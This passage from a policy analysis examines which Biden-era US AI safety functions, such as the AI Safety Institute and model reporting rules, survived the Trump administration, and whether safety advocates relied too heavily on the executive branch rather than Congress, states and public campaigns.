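| Labor and housing guidance on AI | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Published, with no duty to continue the work |

The entries are judgments, and a reasonable reader could change several of them. Ten cases are also too few to separate six explanations that overlap so much. For example, companies tend to support programs they are free to leave, so it is hard to tell whether a program survived because it was voluntary or because companies supported it.

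### Statutes and finished work

The inventories are the only function in the table that Congress had specifically required, and they survived. But Trump had started them in 2020, so his officials had little reason to end them. None of the ten cases shows a statute stopping the administration from ending something it wanted to end. The effect Lewis measured may also be partly due to politics, because Congress is more likely to write an agency into law when the agency already has broad support.

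Statutory authority does not fully explain which functions survived. The institute is the hardest case because it survived without a statute. The reports on large models did not survive, although the Defense Production Act still gave Commerce the power to demand them. Nobody in charge wanted to use that power.

Finished work was more likely to survive than unfinished work, as Lowande and Poznansky would have expected. For example, companies had already answered Commerce's 2024 survey about their largest models, so officials still had that information after Trump revoked the order. The labor and housing guidance had also been published before he took office.

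The chip export rule, which Biden's officials completed before they left office, seems to contradict this. Thrower has written that executive orders are less durable than laws or regulations, and the rule did outlast most of Biden's AI policy on paper, but Trump's officials never enforced it.

Lowande and Poznansky distinguish between a policy, which is what the government orders, and an outcome, which is what happens afterward. The rule was finished as a policy, but its outcome depended on officials refusing licenses month after month. The data center order had a similar weakness. It told agencies to find and lease sites but did not itself set aside any land, so Trump had little to undo.

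The explanation holds up well if "finished" means that the outcome no longer needs anyone's cooperation, but it then covers very little of AI safety policy. Developers keep releasing new models, and a test completed in 2024 can't show whether a model released in 2026 is dangerous.

### Voluntary work and industry support

None of the three functions that put duties directly on companies survived 2025 in working order, which fits the administration's stated dislike of regulation. The labor and housing guidance and the data center order don't fit that explanation. The guidance was voluntary and still lost its official backing, and the order didn't require any company to build on federal land.

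The export controls that Commerce imposed on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 are harder to explain. Officials who had dropped a modest reporting duty now claimed a much stronger power. Their objection to mandates was therefore weaker than it had seemed in 2025, and they set it aside when they thought a model was dangerous.

The industry-support explanation has better evidence, because companies had campaigned for the institute. After Congress failed to write the institute into law in 2024, its supporters turned to the new administration.

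In March 2025, both companies that had testing agreements with the institute submitted comments for the White House's AI Action Plan. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the institute and build on those agreements. OpenAI suggested that a redesigned institute could oversee a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, which would also give companies relief from state AI laws. OpenAI's interest was partly commercial, since having a single federal tester would help it argue against separate rules in each state.

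Americans for Responsible Innovation partly credited industry support for the institute's survival, but the group had an obvious interest in believing its own campaign had worked.

The evidence from officials is weaker. Lutnick's remarks around the renaming and Kratsios's later support for a law to protect the center suggest that officials thought it could be useful to companies. They don't show that lobbying changed anyone's mind, so lobbying's influence on officials is an inference.

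Officials could also answer the congressional criticism without closing the institute. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, objected to diversity provisions. Lutnick could meet objections like that by dropping work on fairness while keeping tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would have been much harder to satisfy a critic who opposed any government examination of private companies' models.

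Companies sometimes disagreed with each other, as they did over the chip export rule, and the rule's opponents got what they wanted. Support from developers may have helped keep the institute open, but it did not get the institute written into law in 2024 or raise its budget in 2026.

### Security, cost and obscurity

Seven of the ten functions had a national security or competition rationale, but of those seven, only frontier model testing and shared computing for researchers clearly survived. Trump's officials shared the main aims of the data center order and the chip rule but rejected Biden's way of pursuing them.

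Lutnick's statement on the renaming had also shown that he was suspicious of the "security" label, so applying it to a measure was not enough to persuade him.

The subject of the work explains the outcomes better inside the institute. Lutnick kept its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but his list of priorities left out watermarking and the use of models to harass people. The same small body handled all of these tasks on the same budget, and none had a statutory basis, so those factors can't explain the difference. This comparison is the best evidence that the subject mattered.

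Even this comparison has an exception, because Lutnick's list also left out models that act maliciously on their own, which Biden's officials had treated as a security risk. His focus on "demonstrable risks" suggests that he also had to see a danger as real to include it.

Low cost explains survival less well. Closing the institute would have saved almost nothing, but the administration closed 18F, another small team. The proposed reports on large models would have cost companies very little, yet they did not survive.

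Lewis expected large agencies to be harder to close than small ones. He found no clear difference in survival between agencies with their own line in the federal budget and those without one, and he found the same when he compared agencies by budget size. His data don't show that being small either protects or endangers an agency.

The inventories may have survived partly because few people outside government read them. That can't explain why the institute survived, because it was one of the best-known parts of Biden's AI policy, and reporters had followed its possible staff cuts and new name for months.

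### Which explanation fits best?

No single explanation fits all ten cases, but the most plausible account has two stages. In January 2025, Trump revoked EO 14110 as one item on a long list in EO 14148, which gives no sign that anyone had weighed the AI provisions one by one. Over the following months, officials decided what to do with the remaining work. They kept a function if it served one of their own aims and no powerful group of companies opposed it.

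This explains why model testing, the inventories, the shared computing and weaker safeguards for agencies survived. It also explains why the chip rule and the reports did not, though it is a guess that officials saw no use for the reports.

This explanation risks being circular, because it is easy to decide afterward that officials had a use for whatever they kept. It is strongest where they had expressed interest beforehand, as Trump did in the inventories in 2020 and Lutnick did in model testing shortly before the renaming. It is weakest for the shared computing program, which the National Science Foundation may have continued only because nobody asked it to stop.

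DNA screening is an exception, because the administration wanted it and it still failed. Trump had ordered a stricter policy than Biden's, but the White House science office missed its deadline and left the work unfinished.

The outcomes changed again in 2026. At the end of 2025, the national security memorandum was still in force, the chip rule had not been formally repealed, and the center could still publish its model reviews. Anyone comparing the cases then would have given more weight to legal form and the security label than the evidence now supports.

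The list of six also leaves out officials' alarm at Anthropic's Mythos model, which was one cause of the growth in frontier-model testing in 2026. The voluntary agreements and the companies' support for testing already existed, but the models now looked more dangerous to the White House.

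## Had AI safety advocates relied too heavily on the executive branch?

AI safety advocates probably did not put too much work into the White House at the expense of Congress. In 2023 an executive order offered the best chance of getting any safety measures soon, and advocates were also active in Congress. A stronger criticism is that they depended on experts and insiders in both branches and did little to win over conservatives or organize public support before the presidency changed hands.

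Here, "advocates" means the researchers, think tanks, campaign groups and funders who wanted policy to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The charge is that before 2025 they put more effort into the executive branch than the likely returns justified, given their alternatives. A fair test has to be based on what they could have known at the time and account for the possibility that success with Biden made later success with Republicans harder.

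### Where the effort went

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of this work by branch of government. The best-documented money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The grants below appear in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and an Open Philanthropy grant list.

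| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 | General funding |
| RAND, a large policy think tank | $5.5 million in April 2023 | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million in May 2023 | Research on biosecurity |
| RAND | $10.5 million in October 2023 | Several projects, including a technology policy training program |
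| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 | Purpose not stated; it later organized a public statement on extinction risk |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nearly $3 million in 2022 | Its first group of policy fellows |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | $3 million over two years | Promoting AI as an issue, policy research and education |

Most of this money went to think tanks, whose work could help officials in either branch. The fellowships, which attracted the most criticism, cost much less.

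Horizon's fellows worked in Congress as well as the executive branch. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in government. Current and former fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and four senators, two from each party.

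Think-tank staff also approached Congress. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked in Biden's White House, circulated a plan to require licenses for advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. That September he testified to a Senate subcommittee, and Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said such testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied for strong safety laws, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It closed in 2025 for lack of money.

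California was the main alternative to Washington. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Campaigns aimed at the public received less attention. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts by the Center for AI Policy's director, estimates that the field had three researchers for every advocate. He had an interest in that conclusion because he was trying to raise money for an advocacy group, but his estimate suggests that the field had too few people trying to persuade anyone in either branch.

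### The reports on fellows and RAND

Some of the early critics Politico quoted in October 2023 were researchers who wanted more regulation of AI, but of a different kind. Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought licensing would protect the largest companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

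Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs on those same companies and spare smaller ones. Horizon said it did not pursue particular policies or choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the program would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks.

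A second Politico report that December called RAND researchers "a driving force" behind EO 14110's reporting requirements, according to the summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023). Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* recounts that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had also worked in Biden's White House, told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had "informed" a major executive action expected the following week.

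An AI researcher complained to Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical help and become an "influence operation", because it had suggested major provisions of Biden's executive order instead of helping officials with their own ideas (Liberty Nation repeats the remark). RAND's spokesperson answered that its job was to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* lists the order among the policy events to which its grantees had contributed.

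RAND's influence on the order was probably narrow but important. The order's reporting duty mattered most for catastrophic risk. It ended the day Trump took office, which makes it the best example for anyone who thinks advocates were wrong to rely on the executive branch.

### Was an order worth pursuing in 2023?

Everyone involved could have known that a new president might revoke the executive order. Stanford researchers raised this possibility within weeks of the signing, and by the end of 2023 Trump had promised to revoke it. But a measure that might not last can still be worth having if the alternative is unlikely to happen.

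A rough calculation makes the choice clearer. Suppose an advocate can work on getting the same measure into an order or into a statute, and that a statute, once passed, would last. The order is the better use of time if:

chance of getting it into an order × chance that the order lasts > chance of getting it into a statute

Under the pessimistic assumption that each party had an even chance of winning the 2024 election and a Republican president was certain to revoke the order, it had a 50 percent chance of lasting. The order would still have been a better choice than legislation if advocates were more than twice as likely to succeed with the White House as with Congress. If they had a 10 percent chance in Congress, for example, they needed just over a 20 percent chance at the White House.

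Advocates very probably had better odds than that, since the White House was already preparing an order and wanted technical advice. Congress had passed a few AI laws, mostly on research, coordination and the government's own use of AI, but none that regulated developers. What people knew in 2023 therefore supports the argument that Congress would do little, and the next three years have not weakened it.

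The calculation leaves out any benefit the order had before it was revoked. Some advocates expected dangerous models within a few years, so they valued speed. The executive branch was fast at some things. Commerce sent developers its first questions within three months of the order. But it was much slower than advocates might have hoped on the provision that mattered most to them, the rule for quarterly reports. Commerce took more than ten months to propose that rule and had not made it final when the order was revoked.

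Advocates can also be criticized for what they did after the order. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who takes AI risks seriously, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that safety institutes were the main success of the period, and that advocates should have concentrated on building, funding and codifying them. He thought institutes could build expertise and credibility while provoking less opposition than regulation did.

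He was writing a month after the election, so he had some benefit of hindsight. But the American institute had lacked a statutory basis since the day Commerce announced it. Congress received the first large joint letter requesting a statute almost nine months later, two weeks after the Republican convention had adopted a platform promising to repeal Biden's order. An earlier campaign might have failed too, since Senator Ted Cruz had objections and Congress was slow. Still, it would have taken little effort, and the criticism doesn't depend on knowing who won the election.

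### Did working with Biden turn Republicans against AI safety?

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that winning an order from one party's president makes the other party hostile to AI safety measures. If Biden's order did lasting damage to support for those measures in Congress, it may have done more harm than good.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who is skeptical of broad regulation, made a version of this case after the 2024 election. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, he criticized Biden's officials for treating every policy as a chance to advance all their other priorities. His main example was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which discusses bias across society and recommends that developers consult environmental and civil society groups, among many others. Ball believed this approach had already turned many Republicans against AI safety, so much that some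 wanted to close the AI Safety Institute.

Conservative writing from the time supports him. In October 2023 the Daily Caller News Foundation retold Politico's story about the fellows as one about a "left-wing" philanthropic organization. A year later, National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) attacked the institute for using $10 million meant for technology upgrades. It also called the institute a regulator, though the institute had no regulatory power.

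Cruz linked the fellows to the same complaint. In 2024 letters to agencies, he named Moskovitz and argued that outside funders were shaping federal policy for their own benefit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The article cautions that officials' ties to CSET do not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated their opinions.

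Much of this hostility concerned things that safety advocates had not asked for. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Republican criticism of Biden's AI policy as mostly vague and often about discrimination, bias and censorship. Advocates did not write the order's sections on equity, but they had attached their main proposal to a document they had little control over. An executive order doesn't need a Republican co-sponsor, who might have insisted on removing those sections. That risk was foreseeable a year before a presidential election.

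The executive route in particular is harder to blame. Politico's criticism of the fellows applied at least as much to those in Congress as to those in the executive branch. SB 1047 had nothing to do with the White House, and Leicht thinks it left an organized opposition that will be ready for the next bill. He attributes part of the trouble to advocates' alliances. When an actors' union endorsed SB 1047, for example, opponents could more easily dismiss the bill as an attempt to slow AI down.

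The damage in Congress also seems to have been limited. In both 2024 and 2026, committees approved bipartisan bills to write the institute into law, so Republicans had not permanently rejected government testing of AI. But the hostility may have ended the institute's only chance of a statute in 2024.

Ball also argued that a Republican administration could be better placed than a Democratic one to take major risks seriously, if advocates made the effort. He called this an opportunity, not a prediction. His view has held up better than that of the many advocates who, by his account, expected a disaster. Trump's officials kept the testing program and expanded it to more companies. They did less well at hiring strong technical people and letting them work, which Ball had most hoped for; Collin Burns was director for four days.

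### Conservatives and the public

In 2025 Leicht returned to the subject with a harsher assessment, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*. It describes how the 2023 approach worked. Politicians knew they did not understand AI and wanted someone to explain it, and experts gave them good information along with warnings about risk. This worked on Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, who founded the first AI safety institute and hosted the first international summit.

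By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and a quick search would tell their staff which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Advocates now needed some other way to make politicians care, and Leicht found three that they lacked:

- **Public pressure.** People say in polls that they support safety rules, but they don't rank AI safety among the issues that matter most to them.
- **A party.** Republicans saw the cause as Democratic, but Democrats had not campaigned on it and did little to defend it after Trump took office.
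- **Low political cost.** Congress can quietly pass cheap, obscure measures with votes from both parties. Many safety proposals were too expensive or too controversial for that.

Leicht's diagnosis, that the order lacked voters who cared about it, fits the failure to defend EO 14110 better than the claim that advocates chose the wrong branch. A bill on the same subject, promoted by the same small group of experts, would have had the same problem. Leicht attributes it partly to an early decision within effective altruism to remain an elite movement.

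Some people objected to that decision at the time. A comment on the forum post *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* cites Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She wrote in 2023, before Trump's victory, that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they did not want to lose influence with AI companies. Her criticism concerns influence with companies more than with the White House.

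It is much less certain what a public campaign could have achieved in 2023. Leicht warned in his first essay that advocates had already lost credibility by stressing dangers that had not appeared, particularly AI-assisted pandemics. A mass campaign would have needed even more vivid warnings. His two essays are in some tension here, since he suggests in one that advocates pushed too early and in the other that they lacked public backing. He might answer that they should have built support slowly and saved their demands for later.

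Events in 2026 partly support Leicht's view on timing. The White House became interested in oversight after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to software, and no earlier campaign had persuaded officials in the same way. But advocates could not have counted on a warning like that. Leicht acknowledged in 2024 that his advice is less convincing if AI might become dangerous suddenly, without smaller incidents first.

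Outreach to conservatives is easier to judge. It required fewer resources than a mass campaign, Republicans already controlled the House, and they win about half of all presidential elections. Advocates did some outreach, including work with Republican senators, but they could have done more without foreseeing the events of 2025.

### What did the executive route leave behind?

The institute and its agreements with developers outlasted the Biden administration, which is the best evidence in the advocates' favor. Advocates could not have been sure in 2023 that this would happen, and they can't take all the credit, since companies and Trump's officials had their own reasons to keep the institute. But few other measures from the period fared as well.

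The claim that trained people stayed in government needs qualifying. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* states that every fellow who completed the program stayed in "policy and public service roles". That category can include jobs outside government, and Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* reports that most of Biden's senior AI officials went to universities and think tanks, and that some joined the AI industry.

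Temporary posts were a particular weakness. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, the political scientist Rob Reich says that Stanford lent him to the government full time from April to January. Such loans bring in expertise quickly, but the expertise leaves when the loan ends. The 2025 cuts then fell hardest on recent hires with permanent jobs. Some specialists stayed, including Paul Christiano at the NIST center. The investment in people was therefore not wasted, but it did not build a large or secure staff.

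Fellowships were still a reasonable bet in 2023. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts and would then not need his program. The offices lacked those experts, and some critics of the fellows agreed that this was why the network had grown so fast.

### How strategy changed in 2025 and 2026

After 2025, advocates put more effort into states, elections and conservative allies. Leicht had advised against the state work in 2025. He called state bills "poisoned wins" because he expected opponents to blame the safety movement for every unpopular provision, and he doubted that state laws could do much about the most dangerous systems.

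Advocates went ahead with narrower bills than SB 1047. In September 2025 Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from the state senator whose bill he had vetoed a year earlier. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. According to Rubin, the RAISE Act requires developers of powerful models to report incidents of critical harm and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

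So far Leicht's warning looks too pessimistic. Trump's order could not cancel these laws, and they gave Congress something to bargain over. Without state laws to escape, companies would have had less reason to accept the safety duties in Obernolte and Trahan's federal bill. But the political harm he feared may still come, since Congress could override the state laws without putting much in their place.

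Outreach to the right became a more explicit aim. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht called for a careful reconciliation between safety advocates and the "tech right", the investors and executives with influence in Trump's White House. He had also warned that renaming AI safety "AI security" would fool nobody unless advocates gave up some of their old demands.

By May 2026, AI safety advocates had other potential allies on the right. Tech executives persuaded Trump to postpone his order on frontier models that month, but *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that much of his own movement favored regulating AI. Those supporters may be more useful to advocates than the tech right because they have no AI investments to protect.

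Both sides also began putting money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic has its own commercial interests, so its donation is not simply safety advocacy.

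The organizations that train and fund people in the field also changed their advice. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, now recommends advocacy as an often neglected career and points out that research papers don't guarantee action. *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the research organization GovAI, describes plans for a larger presence in Washington and more support for careers outside research and policy.

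Funding has grown much faster, though not mainly for politics. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Those totals don't show how much goes to persuading voters or politicians.
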